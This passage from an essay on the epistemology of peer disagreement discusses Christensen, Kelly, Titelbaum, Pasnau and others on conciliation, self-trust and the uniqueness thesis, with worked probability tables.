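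Vavova (2013), in *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement*, argues that being rationally very confident in a belief does not exempt you from revising it when peers disagree. She thinks the factors that justify low confidence, such as how hard the evidence is to evaluate and what you already expected your peers to think, can make disagreement less significant. If you were cautious about a hard question partly because you expected your peers to disagree, you learn little when one of them does.

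### The Holocaust denier

Thomas Kelly raises a different objection to the independence principle. You have a great deal of evidence that the Holocaust happened, and you are rightly very confident that it did. You then meet someone who denies it because he is grossly ignorant of that evidence. Kelly doubts that you would have enough left to discredit the denier once you had set aside your reasons for believing that the Holocaust happened. If you wouldn't, the principle seems to require you to become much less confident, which is absurd.

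The Holocaust denier Kelly describes is easy to discount. You can find out that he has read almost nothing on the subject by asking him, and you can know that ignorance makes people less reliable without assuming that the Holocaust happened. The objection is stronger if we imagine a denier who is clever and has read all the documents. Your main complaint is then that he misreads them, and you would normally rely on your own reading to establish that.

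Part of Christensen's answer is that the independence principle only tells you how to assess the other person. You need a further principle to get from that assessment to a change of belief, and he compares two candidates:

- You must move towards the other person's view insofar as your independent assessment fails to give you good reason to think that you are better informed or reasoned better.
- You must move insofar as your independent assessment gives you good reason to think that the other person is equally well informed and equally likely to have reasoned correctly.

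Christensen compares two principles using the example of a man in a foil hat who tells you that Elvis appeared in his morning waffle and that almost everyone without a foil hat is deluded. The man disputes nearly everything you believe, so you have almost no neutral evidence that you are the better judge. Under the first principle, you need such evidence to keep your beliefs, so you would have to doubt nearly all of them. Christensen prefers the second principle, under which you revise your beliefs only as far as neutral evidence shows that the man is your equal. You have just as little evidence of that, so you need not revise much.

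The second principle also helps justify discounting a denier who rejects the archives, the testimony and the competence of all historians. The more of your beliefs someone rejects, the less neutral evidence you have that they are your equal, and so the less their disagreement should move you. Christensen welcomes this consequence, but its drawback is that an extreme crank can be easier to dismiss than a moderate one. The principle also gives less weight to people whose abilities you can't judge, whereas Croce would have you treat them much as you would treat peers.

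### When someone disagrees with you again and again

Christensen's other answer deals with the seminar case from the previous section, in which you gradually stop regarding someone as a peer because they keep disagreeing with you. He compares people to almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of the facts they list, and the remaining 1% are right about only 1% of them. You have good reason to think that yours is a reliable one, because you know its publisher. You know nothing about a stranger's almanac except these proportions. If we assume that the facts are yes-or-no claims and that the almanacs' errors are independent, we can work out how confident you should be that yours is right about the first fact you look up:

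| Disagreements in a row | Chance that your almanac is right about the first fact |
|---|---|
| 0 (before you compare) | 98% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 99.7% |
| 17 | 99.98% |

A single disagreement between two almanacs is quite likely to be an ordinary error in one of them. Two reliable almanacs would hardly ever disagree several times in a row, so repeated disagreement is strong evidence that one of them is worthless. Since you already had reason to trust yours, you can go back to believing it. The argument depends only on how often the almanacs disagree, not on what they contain.

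So a conciliationist can allow you to demote someone whose only visible fault is that they keep disagreeing with you. But you must start out more confident in yourself than in a random member of the group, for a reason that doesn't come from the disputed questions. With the almanacs, the reason is that you know the publisher. It is less clear what the reason would be with people, because those with the worst judgement may be just as sure of themselves. The claims also have to be largely independent. If a political opponent disagrees with you about 20 things because of one difference in values, those are not 20 separate signs that one of you has hopeless judgement.

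### Attempts to repair or replace the principle

It is unclear what counts as "the reasoning behind" your belief. Almost anything you believe might support it indirectly, and if you set all of that aside, you can't assess anyone. Christensen's rough suggestion is to set aside only what you have good reason to think is in dispute. If your friend agrees that each share is $42.87 before rounding up but still insists on $45, you may use the $42.87 figure against her. Similarly, if the well-read Holocaust denier admits that nearly all historians disagree with him, you could use that fact in assessing him. But you can't apply this rule as soon as you hear the other person's conclusion, because you first have to find out where your reasoning and theirs diverge. Christensen also leaves open what to do about steps that the other person has neither accepted nor denied.

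Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out a further ambiguity. "The reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean the particular piece of reasoning you went through (a token) or any reasoning of the same type. If you need to set aside only the token, it seems you could do the same sum again and use the new result against your friend, which would make the principle very easy to evade. If you must set aside the whole type, it is hard to see how rechecking your work could ever help, though we normally think it does.

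*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's principle and to a more widely applicable revision of it, then defends a third version that avoids them. As the title suggests, conciliationists who adopt this third version can rule out fewer steadfast responses.

Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, tries to explain the extreme cases differently. He rejects both the extreme conciliatory and extreme steadfast views, and proposes that whether you should revise your confidence substantially depends on its "net resilience". A degree of confidence is resilient, roughly, if it should not change much in response to new evidence. This would explain why you can be equally confident of two things, yet need to revise only one of them substantially when a peer disagrees. On this account, you can't know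 how much a peer's disagreement should affect your opinions without looking at how well supported they are.

A more recent defence, *More Hope for Conciliationism*, separates the problems peculiar to peer disagreement from those about higher-order evidence in general. It concludes that the conciliatory view probably follows if evidence that you may have reasoned badly should affect your opinion about the original question. Conciliationists who argue this way don't have to solve every problem about higher-order evidence within the theory of disagreement, but their case depends on a premise that many opponents reject.

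## Whether the original evidence still counts

In 2006, Kelly doubted that your opinion on the original question should depend on evidence that you may have reasoned badly. He defended the right-reasons view, on which, if two peers share their evidence and one has judged it correctly, that person may keep their belief and the other should change their mind.

One objection is that peers are in symmetrical positions, so neither can favour their own view. Kelly replies that peers have equal ability and information but don't always use them equally well, just as two equally good chess players don't always draw. If you have weighed the evidence better on this occasion, that is a relevant difference between you and your peer, and you can believe you have done so without thinking that your peer is generally a worse judge.

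### A ledger of the evidence

Kelly also argues that you need not suspend judgement even if peers' opinions count as evidence. Suppose that you and a peer share some evidence, E, which supports a claim, H. You rightly conclude that H is true, and your peer wrongly concludes that it is false. Once you have talked, you both have three things to go on:

- the original evidence, E
- the fact that you judged H to be true on the basis of E
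- the fact that your peer judged H to be false on the basis of E

If the two judgements have equal weight, they cancel out, and E still favours H.

But one of those judgements was part of your evidence before your peer spoke. Suppose, for example, that E makes the odds of H 4 to 1, and that each judgement multiplies or divides the odds by 3.

| What is in the ledger | Odds of H | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
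| E | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| E and your judgement | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |
| E, your judgement and your peer's | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

If your own judgement is evidence, your odds on H should have been 12 to 1 before the conversation, and your peer's opinion lowers them to 4 to 1. If your judgement adds nothing to E, because you based it on E, you start at 4 to 1 and your peer's opinion lowers the odds to 4 to 3, a credence of about 0.57. Either way, you should become less confident but still think H more likely than not, which is all Kelly needs here. That result depends on the figures. If your judgement added nothing and your peer's divided the odds by 5 instead of 3, you would end up thinking H slightly more likely to be false.

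### Counting the same evidence twice

You can avoid losing confidence by holding that neither judgement adds anything to E. Kelly offered an argument for this in 2006, though he did not think it decisive. If you ask your peer why they hold their opinion, they will list the considerations in E, without adding "and I believe it" as a further reason. So if you count your peer's opinion as well as E, you seem to be counting E twice.

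Kelly compares this to car insurance. Teenagers drive more recklessly than other people, so insurers have reason to consider a driver's age. But if an insurer knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, the teenager's age would no longer matter. Statisticians say the facts about the driving "screen off" the age. Perhaps E screens off people's opinions about E in the same way.

The comparison assumes too much. Kelly's insurer knows how reckless the teenager is, whereas you have E but may be wrong about what it supports. You are more like an insurer who has formed an impression of the teenager from a few hours of film of them driving. A second viewer's impression would be useful even though you both watched the same film.

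The comparison with the film also shows what is wrong with the simple arithmetic of the ledger. Your peer's opinion is not a separate sign that H is false, as a new witness would be. It is a sign that you have misread E, so it casts doubt on the first line of the ledger. Suppose that H is 90% likely if you have read E correctly, and 10% likely if your peer has. Your credence in H then depends on how much you trust your own reading:

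| Your confidence that you read E correctly | Credence in H |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

The equal weight view puts you in the bottom row. You stay in the top row only if you are just as sure of your reading after learning that a peer rejects it. Kelly's position in 2006 suggested another possibility. He agreed that a peer's opinion should affect what you think about E, but doubted that it should also affect what you think about H. You might then end up thinking, "H is true, but my evidence probably doesn't support it," which few philosophers want to call reasonable.

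Kelly also argues from disagreements that happen not to exist. Philosophers have long been divided over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side, the survivors' unanimity would not be evidence that they were right. Kelly also imagines a world with the same arguments as ours, in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to find the same side convincing. He doubts that students who know all the arguments should reach different conclusions in the two worlds. The tyrant example is convincing, but only because we know why nobody disagrees. In the imagined world, nobody was forced to agree, and if people who are usually good at assessing arguments reached the same verdict independently, that is some evidence about how good the arguments are.

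### Kelly's change of mind

By 2010, Kelly had come to think that evidence about how well you have judged the original evidence usually does affect what you should believe about the hypothesis. If you give your peer's opinion no weight, you are treating it as certain that the mistake is theirs. You are not entitled to that certainty, even if you judged the original evidence perfectly, because you are fallible.

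He compares this to choosing between two job offers while drunk. Even if you weigh the reasons flawlessly, you should be less confident of your choice than if you were sober. Being drunk gives you reason to trust your judgment less, but it isn't a reason for or against either job.

On Kelly's total evidence view, E still counts, along with the peers' opinions. If E strongly supports H and two peers disagree about H, the reasonable credence will usually be above 0.5 but lower than E alone would justify. Kelly says the credence drops because the two opposing opinions increase the share of your evidence that favours agnosticism. This doesn't fit conditionalisation, under which two pieces of evidence that exactly cancel out leave the odds unchanged, however large a share of the total they make up. His point that we lack a God's-eye view explains the drop better, because the disagreement is a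 reason to doubt your reading of E.

Kelly thinks there is no general answer to how much E should count. When your friend's answer is $450, more than the whole bill, what you know about the bill outweighs that answer almost completely. If a very large number of peers judge E independently and split evenly, their opinions outweigh E almost completely, and everyone should suspend judgement. This flexibility lets the view fit our intuitions about many cases but makes it hard to test, because it doesn't predict a credence for the cases in between.

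The view also relies on Kelly's answer to the thermometer comparison, that people who read E correctly have better reason to trust their reading. Kelly calls this "upward epistemic push", meaning that good evidence for H also helps to justify the belief that it is good evidence for H. He supports it with an argument he credits to Nick Beckstead. Suppose E is all your evidence. You can recognise that E supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon, and you can't be relying on further evidence to do so, because you have none. The argument shows that you can sometimes see what your evidence supports without independent confirmation, but not how much of that justification remains once a peer has looked at the same evidence and denied that it supports your belief.

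### When both people are wrong

Suppose you and a friend study a complicated body of evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3 in a hypothesis, H. You both misjudge it: you arrive at 0.7 and your friend at 0.9. You both accept the equal weight view, so you split the difference at 0.8. Kelly objects that, on that view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for you both, and any lower credence would be unreasonable. Yet if you asked each other for your reasons, you would both give the same considerations, which on the whole count against H.

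He argues that the problem arises even for one person. If averaging the opinions of two or more peers settles what they should believe, it should also settle what someone who hasn't yet met any peers should believe. The average of one opinion is that opinion, so if you had come to 0.7 on your own, 0.7 would be the reasonable credence, and if you had come to 0.6, 0.6 would be. There would then be no difference between believing something and believing it rationally. Elga's rule doesn't average opinions, but it also has you set aside your reasoning from E, so its defenders need an answer too.

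The example of 0.7 and 0.9 is less damaging than it looks. A bystander who knew only that two reliable people had independently become confident of H could reasonably become confident of it too. Kelly also accepts that if enough reliable people independently made the same mistake, it would become reasonable for them to believe the conclusion. He and his opponents therefore agree that shared opinions can justify a belief that E doesn't support. They disagree about whether two opinions are enough when both people still have E.

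### A rational response and a rational belief

Christensen replies that you can respond correctly to new information and still end up with an irrational belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack hears a bump in the night and believes, without good reason, that there is an intruder. When he finds nobody upstairs, he sensibly infers that the intruder is downstairs, but his belief that there is an intruder remains unjustified.

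Similarly, moving to 0.8 could be the right response to your friend's opinion even if 0.8 isn't a rational credence. You misjudged E before the conversation, and the conversation didn't correct that. Tal's *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* quotes a passage in which Christensen says that we can't expect a principle about disagreement to undo every other mistake a person might be making.

Kelly thinks a reply of this kind fails when only one person has made a mistake. Suppose E supports a credence of 0.2. You judge it correctly, your friend arrives at 0.8, and you both move to 0.5. The reply implies that your new credence is rational and your friend's isn't, which Kelly thinks can't be right because you now have the same evidence and the same credence.

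It seems less strange if we distinguish, as Christensen does, between a belief that the evidence supports and a belief that someone has reached properly. A student can get the right answer by making two mistakes that cancel out. Similarly, 0.5 might be the right credence for both of you, even though only you reached it without a mistake. But the distinction doesn't determine which credence you and your friend should have had instead of 0.8 in the earlier case.

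### Who is required to conciliate

The philosopher Brian Weatherson has suggested that conciliationists could avoid the problem by requiring people to conciliate only if their original credence was rational. The rule would then not apply to the two people who misjudged the evidence, so meeting at 0.8 would not make them rational.

The restricted rule requires people to conciliate only if they responded rationally to the original evidence. If at most one of two disagreeing peers can be rational, this rule exempts anyone who has made a mistake and requires anyone who hasn't to move towards an irrational opinion. Tal compares this to requiring cyclists to wear helmets only if they are not going to have an accident. We conciliate because we might be the one who is wrong, and Christensen holds that part of being rational is taking account of the fact that we sometimes respond badly to evidence.

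The rule also has a strange consequence. If you believe you have followed it correctly, you must believe that your original credence was rational and your peer's was not. But then you seem to have had no reason to change your credence, and you should go back to the original. These objections are persuasive as long as peers who respond differently to the same evidence can't both be rational, but some philosophers think they can.

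Another option is to say that conciliating is necessary but not sufficient for a rational belief. Tal replies with the example of Fixit, who misjudges her evidence and then meets a peer who has judged it correctly. She reconsiders everything, sees that her peer's credence is the right one, and adopts it. She has done nothing wrong, although she never split the difference. This counts against a rule that you must always compromise from your original credence. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that disagreement is a reason to doubt yourself, because Fixit did doubt herself before she found her mistake.

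Christensen later proposed a rule that starts from the credence your evidence actually supports and adjusts it for how reliable someone in your position would be. If you and your friend hold credences of 0.7 and 0.9 but the evidence supports 0.3, you would both start from 0.3, so you couldn't make 0.8 rational just by meeting halfway.

Tal objects that if you knew you had followed this rule, you would know what E supports and would have no reason to adjust anything. So you can follow it only while doubting that you have. That looks like akrasia, which here means holding a belief you judge to be irrational. Christensen accepts this kind of doubt, but thinks it should change your credence only if it indicates that a different credence would be more accurate. Tal answers that if rationality requires you to aim at accuracy, and you shouldn't believe that any other credence would be more accurate,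 you should conclude that yours is rational after all.

Tal's last step is doubtful. Suppose you guess that there are 412 sweets in a jar. You can be almost certain that some other number would be a better guess without knowing which one, so it makes sense to stay with 412. Similarly, you could suspect that you have misjudged what your evidence supports without having any reason to raise or lower your confidence.

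### Can you be rationally mistaken about rationality?

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues from the irrationality of akrasia to something close to Kelly's original view. He holds that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". Misleading evidence can often make a false belief rational, but Titelbaum thinks this can't happen with false beliefs about what rationality requires, at least when we can know the truth a priori, without relying on experience.

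His first argument is by contradiction. Suppose your situation requires you to believe H, but also permits you to believe that believing H is irrational. Then some fully rational state of mind includes the second belief, and it must also include belief in H, because your situation requires it. Someone in that state believes H while thinking it irrational to do so, which is akrasia. If akrasia is always irrational, the state is both fully rational and irrational, which is a contradiction.

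Conciliationists can accept this argument and say that a peer's disagreement changes what rationality requires, so that you no longer have to believe H. So Titelbaum also needs to rule out rational mistakes about what other situations require, such as the one you were in before your peer spoke. He suggests that anyone can work out by reflection what a situation requires, whether or not they are in it, and that no testimony can outweigh the justification this provides. He concludes that the peer who judged the shared evidence correctly should keep their opinion.

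This is hard to accept in the case of Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen. Suppose her fuel calculation was correct. On this view, if her evidence required her to believe that she could reach Hawaii, no amount of evidence about her altitude could make it rational for her to believe that her evidence didn't require this. Yet most of us think that she should take the possibility of a mistake very seriously. Titelbaum's thesis, as he states it, forbids false beliefs about what rationality requires, but not doubt. It takes a further argument to show that it would be irrational for Aisha, or someone whose peer disagrees, to become unsure.

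*It's OK to Make Mistakes: Against the Fixed Point Thesis* (2017) begins from the thought that we can be rational and still mistaken about any subject, including rationality. This leads to inconsistent requirements if we also hold that akrasia is irrational and that the requirements of rationality apply to everyone. Titelbaum avoids the inconsistency by denying that mistakes about rationality can be rational. His opponents can accept such mistakes if they give up one of the other two claims.

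Weatherson gives up the claim that akrasia is always irrational. In his example, Frances correctly believes that she may lie to prevent a serious wrong, until brilliant professors persuade her that lying is never permissible. A man with an axe then asks her where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie, and that she should also believe lying is wrong, because she has excellent testimony that it is. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors is also a reason to do as they say. If their expertise is good enough to settle what Frances should believe about lying, it is unclear why it would not affect what she should do.

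Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010) suggests why we might judge such people in two ways at once. She argues that someone who ignores misleading evidence about their own reliability can still know what they knew before, but is unreasonable because they are following a bad policy. If you correctly work out that you owe $43 and ignore your friend's answer of $45, your belief is true and your arithmetic supports it. But if you ignored your friend every time you disagreed, you would also do so when the mistake was yours.

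## Self-trust, private evidence and the possibility of two rational answers

Kelly's early defence of standing firm applies only to the person who judged the evidence correctly. Other defences would apply to both people. If one of them worked, it would justify a view Richard Feldman heard from students in a course he taught on religion. They included theists and atheists who respected one another and concluded that "reasonable people can disagree". In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman asks whether peers who have shared their evidence can both be reasonable in holding opposite beliefs, and whether one of them can reasonably keep a belief while granting that the other's is reasonable too. He answers no to both.

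Feldman uses "reasonable" to mean supported by the evidence. A hostage may be better off expecting to be released, but that doesn't give the hostage more evidence than a reporter at the scene has.

### Evidence you cannot share

Peter van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom van Inwagen considered a formidably able philosopher, rejected this belief even though he understood every argument van Inwagen could give for it. To explain how he could still be justified in keeping the belief, van Inwagen tentatively suggested that he might have some insight that Lewis lacked and that he didn't know how to communicate. This requires only that he can't yet put the insight into words. Similarly, experienced doctors sometimes sense that a patient is seriously ill before they can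 say why.

The Overcoming Bias post *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* complains that Lewis's opponents seem reduced to saying "just because, that's why". *Reasonable Disagreement*, on the same blog, points out that van Inwagen was objecting to a double standard, in which people demand sufficient evidence for religious beliefs but not for others. He wasn't trying to show that any particular philosophical belief is justified. The post still argues on his behalf that some of what shapes philosophers' views must be incommunicable, because they disagree about many important questions and nothing they can tell one another fully explains why. But an incommunicable prejudice would explain the disagreement as well as an incommunicable insight would, and Lewis could claim an insight too.

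Feldman illustrates this with the college quad, where this time you seem to see the dean and your friend seems to see nobody. You can't show each other your visual experiences, so each of you has private evidence, but Feldman argues that you should both suspend judgement once you have told each other what you see. His principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence". You learn from your friend's report that there is evidence against the dean's being there, even though you can't inspect it. Feldman parodies someone who accepts all this and still stands firm because their own insight supports their belief.

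The principle has exceptions. If you learn that a hidden card is the two of clubs, you learn that it is black, which on its own would be some evidence that it is the ace of spades, but you also learn that it isn't the ace. In the quad case, you have no further information that cancels your friend's evidence.

You know your own experience better than your friend's, but this gives you only a small advantage. Suppose the dean is on the quad half the time and each of you sees correctly 90% of the time. If you were certain how things looked to your friend, the two experiences would cancel out, and your credence that the dean is there should be 50%. If there is a 10% chance that your friend is joking and would say either thing at random, it should be about 59%. The advantage disappears once you are sure that your friend is sincere.

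On Michael Huemer's agent-centred account of evidence, the advantage might be larger. An experience can be evidence for the person who has it without being evidence in the same way for anyone else. If something seems true to you, you have some reason to believe it without first having to establish that you are reliable. How things seem to someone else gives you a reason only if you have grounds for thinking that person reliable. This difference could matter a great deal when a stranger contradicts you, but with a peer you already have those grounds. Huemer's account explains why your experience and your peer's give you reasons in different ways, but showing that yours should count for more takes a further argument.

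### Trusting yourself

Several philosophers have looked for that argument in the fact that nobody can think without relying on their own mind. Richard Foley points out that you can't defend your faculties without using them, so you have to trust yourself to some extent without proof. He thinks consistency then requires you to trust other people's opinions by default too, because their faculties are much like yours and you learned many of your beliefs from other people. But he thinks this trust lapses when they contradict you, unless you have a special reason to think they are in a better position to judge. Ralph Wedgwood argues that your own intuitions can guide you directly, whereas another person's can guide you only through your beliefs about them. He concludes that it is rational to have a basic trust in your own intuitions that you don't have in anyone else's.

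Enoch replies to the horse-race argument in a similar way, saying that you can only judge other people's reliability from your own point of view. Lee suggests that Enoch could use this to distinguish two kinds of rationality. Someone who hasn't tasted the disputed chocolate mousse has only the word of two equally good judges, and should trust them equally. Lee has tasted it, so the evidence from Lee's point of view includes the taste. It might therefore be rational for Lee, though not for the outsider, to trust Solomon less. Lee rejects this defence because you can see from your own point of view that you are fallible.

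The flaw in the argument is clearer when a novice contradicts an expert. The novice, too, has to judge other people from their own point of view and is guided directly only by their own intuitions. If that were enough to justify discounting a peer, it would also justify a novice chess player in discounting a grandmaster who rejects their move. Comparing verdicts wouldn't correct the novice either, because nobody can score higher than you when you mark their answers against your own. As Lee notes, on Enoch's account your friend's being right, as you see it, is evidence that she is as reliable as you, but never that she is more reliable.

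Enoch and Foley don't think that novices should ignore experts. Enoch says that a person's record, as you see it, is a significant part of your evidence about them but not all of it, and Foley allows for special reasons to defer to someone. The novice knows that the grandmaster wins tournaments. But you have the same sort of evidence about a peer, because you have compared their past successes with yours. It is unclear why a record should override self-trust when it shows that someone is better than you, but not when it shows that they are just as good.

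Suppose you are right about 60% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and your errors are independent of the other person's. How confident you should be that you are the one who is wrong depends on how reliable they are:

| How often the other person is right | Chance that you are wrong if you disagree |
|---|---|
| 95% | 93% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 60% | 50% |

As the other person's reliability falls towards yours, your confidence that you are right should rise gradually to 50%, with no jump when they become your peer. A defender of self-trust could avoid a jump by adding a fixed bonus, such as doubling the odds in your favour in every disagreement. You would still defer to the 95% expert, and you would be 67% confident when you disagreed with a peer. But you would also be 56% confident that you were right and the 70% judge was wrong, even though you know they are a better judge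 than you. The need to use your own mind doesn't explain why you should get a bonus or how large it should be.

In *Epistemic Self-Trust and Doxastic Disagreements*, Peter likewise argues that self-trust gives you no reason to stand firm. You must trust your faculties before you can prove them reliable, but this isn't the same as trusting them more than other people's. When you accept that your friend is as good at arithmetic as you are, and lower your confidence because she disagrees, you are relying on your own judgement throughout.

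### How good an instrument are you?

Roger White points out that if you treat yourself as a measuring instrument, it seems your credence in any conclusion you reach should equal the reliability you expected of yourself beforehand. This is awkward because, if you expected to be right 70% of the time, you would have to stay 70% confident even when your evidence is overwhelming.

In *Veiled Disagreement* (2014), Pasnau replies that we should measure reliability more finely. If you get 90% of arithmetic questions right overall, but 98% of word problems and only 60% of graph questions, you should start at 90% and move to 98% when you see that the question is a word problem. If the answer then strikes you as obvious, you can ask how often you are right about word problems whose answers strike you as obvious. The strength of your evidence still matters because it affects which of your past performances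 are relevant. You should then ask the same questions about your peer. This makes the comparison with an instrument much more plausible, although you may not know your own record in such detail, let alone your peer's.

Pasnau also proposes a way to examine both people's reasoning without favouring your own. You imagine knowing everything about the dispute except which of the two people you are and which of the contested claims you accept. Suppose Anna solved a word problem with an equation, whereas Tommy picks option C for every word problem. Behind this "veil of ignorance", you can easily tell whose answer to prefer. But if the dispute comes down to a principle that one person finds obvious and the other doesn't, the veil hides your own sense of what is obvious, and you may have nothing left to decide with. Enoch would say that this leads to scepticism. Pasnau thinks that if it does, it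 is better to admit it than to assume that your peer is wrong. He adds that we often exaggerate our own competence, and that someone losing their mind might be the last to know.

### Self-trust as something worth having for its own sake

A year later, *Disagreement and the value of self-trust* (Pasnau, 2015) defended standing firm in a different way. In Pasnau's example, Mike thinks it is wrong to tax the wealthy to help the poor, and Elinor thinks it is one of a government's most important tasks. They have talked at length, and each considers the other about equally intelligent and well informed. Pasnau assumes that they should both suspend judgement if only evidence and truth matter. But he thinks that confidence in your own view has value in itself, even when it leads you to false beliefs. This value can permit Mike and Elinor to keep their opinions, but it doesn't oblige them to, and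 Pasnau would admire someone who suspended judgement instead.

Pasnau argues that we do value self-trust, noting that even Elga, who defends equal weight, worries about "spinelessness" and a "lack of self-trust". One objection is that this gives Mike a reason to want to hold his belief, not a reason to think it true. Pasnau replies that evidence alone never determines what we should believe, because it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Only a sceptic requires certainty, and nobody believes everything that is slightly more likely than not, so some other value must set the threshold.

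Pasnau is right that we need a threshold, but a low threshold alone can't justify keeping your own belief over its opposite. If Elinor's disagreement leaves Mike 50% confident, he can keep his belief only if the threshold is 50% or lower. At that threshold he could just as well believe that he is wrong. So self-trust would have to favour one answer, not just lower the standard of evidence for all of them.

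Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, also thinks the conflict is between two aims. If you aim to believe whatever is most probably true on all your evidence, including what your peers say, you should suspend judgement. If you aim to base your beliefs only on objective evidence and argument, you should keep your belief, even though it is then less likely to be true. Conciliationists can accept both claims, because they are concerned with the first aim. You can also work on an idea without believing it. Feldman suggests that the search for truth may go best if people argue for what seems true to them, whether or not they are justified in believing it.

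### Can the same evidence support two opinions?

Perhaps your peer's disagreement needn't worry you because you have both responded rationally to the evidence. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to any claim. Permissivists deny this. Gideon Rosen, whom Feldman quotes, thinks it obvious that jurors can disagree about a difficult case, or palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being unreasonable.

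Feldman defends uniqueness with the example of a detective who has equally strong evidence against Lefty and Righty. She knows that only one of them is guilty, so the evidence against Lefty is also evidence that Righty is innocent, and vice versa. She should therefore suspend judgement rather than choose which of them to believe guilty, even if she heard the strong evidence against Lefty first and already believes him guilty.

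This example is too symmetrical to settle the question. In a less symmetrical case, one detective might give more weight to Lefty's having embezzled money, and another to Righty's suspected affair. Feldman says that they should discuss their reasons for weighing the evidence as they do, and that if they have none, they should stop relying on those weights. Permissivists can reply that everyone, including Feldman, must eventually rely on judgments they can't give further reasons for.

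Bayesians have a precise way of describing such differences. Suppose two people watch someone toss a coin of unknown bias. Ann starts with no preference among the possible biases. Ben starts out expecting the coin to be roughly fair, as if he had Ann's starting opinions and had already seen nine heads and nine tails. Both then conditionalise without making a mistake. These are their credences that the next toss will land heads:

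| Tosses so far | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5, with 4 heads | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 50, with 40 heads | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 500, with 400 heads | 0.80 | 0.79 |

If both starting points are reasonable, 0.71 and 0.56 both seem reasonable after five tosses. The difference nearly disappears after 500, so even if permissivism is true, it may not justify much disagreement when people share plenty of evidence of this kind. In philosophy and politics, people may also disagree about what counts as evidence for what, and more evidence won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

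White's main argument for uniqueness is that permissivism would make it pointless to examine the evidence. Suppose the evidence at a trial permits you to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Whether you studied it for weeks or took a pill that gave you one of these beliefs at random, you would end up with a belief that the evidence permits. If you think studying the evidence is a better way to find the truth than taking the pill, you must think the evidence points towards the truth, and it can't point to both guilt and innocence.

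Permissivists answer that the pill isn't as good from your perspective, because you think your standards for weighing evidence are a good guide to the truth. If the evidence supports guilt by your standards, you should expect a pill that made you believe in his innocence to mislead you. The same evidence may support innocence by someone else's standards. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, report that Kelly, Miriam Schoenfield and Christopher Meacham reply in this way. On their view, White and others have shown at most that a single person can't rationally take either of two attitudes to the same evidence, which leaves open whether two people can rationally take different ones.

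### Whether conciliationists need uniqueness

Kelly has argued that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. If you know that your credence of 0.7 and your friend's of 0.5 are both perfectly reasonable responses to the evidence, it is unclear why either of you should revise your credence. *Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality* treats equal weight and uniqueness as separate theses, the first about how much weight to give a peer's attitude and the second about how many attitudes the evidence makes rational.

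Some conciliationists say they can do without uniqueness because they care about who is right, not only about who is rational. For example, two weather forecasters might use different but equally reasonable methods and have been equally accurate over many years. If one gives rain a 70% chance today and the other 50%, you would be foolish to consider only the first forecast just because you know its method is reasonable. If you are the first forecaster, you have the same reason to take the second one's opinion into account. Elga's definition of a peer also concerns how likely each of you is to be mistaken if you disagree, and you can't both be right even if you are both rational.

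A permissivist who wants to stand firm must therefore say that you may expect your own standards to be more accurate than your friend's, which means she isn't your peer in Elga's sense. If you expect this because your standards have worked better in the past, a conciliationist will agree that you should give her less weight. If you expect it only because her answers are wrong by your standards, you are again marking her answers against your own. So permissivism can explain how both of you were reasonable before you spoke, but it can't by itself justify ignoring each other afterwards.

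### The social argument

Dogramaci and Horowitz defend uniqueness by arguing that we urge one another to be rational because this helps us share the work of gathering and assessing evidence. If uniqueness is true, everyone who is rational would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, so you can accept a rational person's conclusion without worrying, as you would have to if permissivism were true, about whether you would have drawn it yourself.

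Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, object that someone's being rational isn't enough reason to adopt their opinion. Suppose some polls have made you 70% confident that most voters favour a party, and you meet a rational person who is 80% confident. If they have seen your polls and some others, you should move to 80%. If they have seen none of your polls, only different ones, you should go higher than 80%, to about 90% if you both started at even odds and the polls are independent.

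They also object that you can benefit from someone's evidence even if they started with a different opinion, as long as you know what it was. Suppose a machine spoils 5% of its products if it is sound and 20% if it is faulty. A colleague who was 25% confident that it was faulty inspects some of its products and is now 62% confident. Your colleague's odds have risen from 1:3 to about 1.6:1, so the inspection must have multiplied them by about 4.8. If you started at even odds, you should now be about 83% confident, even though you don't know how many spoiled products your colleague found. Pettigrew and Weisberg do this with upco, a rule for combining credences by multiplying them.

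They conclude that what matters is knowing where other people started. Everyone could ensure this by starting in the same place, but that could be a mere convention, like driving on the same side of the road. This is a good reply when the rival hypotheses involve definite chances, as in the machine case. You and your colleague then agree about how strongly each spoiled product counts in favour of a fault, and differ only about how likely a fault was to begin with. The detectives, however, disagree about how strongly an affair or an embezzlement counts as evidence of guilt. If one reported only a change in confidence, the other couldn't use it to work out how far to change their own mind.

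## Whether conciliation leads to general doubt or rejects itself

Many people who seem to be your peers disagree with you about whether God exists, whether we have free will or whether abortion is permissible. You and your friend can check the restaurant bill with a calculator, but nothing similar will settle these questions. If you gave all these people equal weight, you might have few firm opinions left about anything controversial. Elga, who raises this objection against his own view, calls the result "spinelessness". Suppose you and nine philosophers you count as peers divide evenly among five rival theories of free will. If you assume that one of the theories is true and that each of you is equally likely to have found it, your credence in your own theory should be only 0.2.

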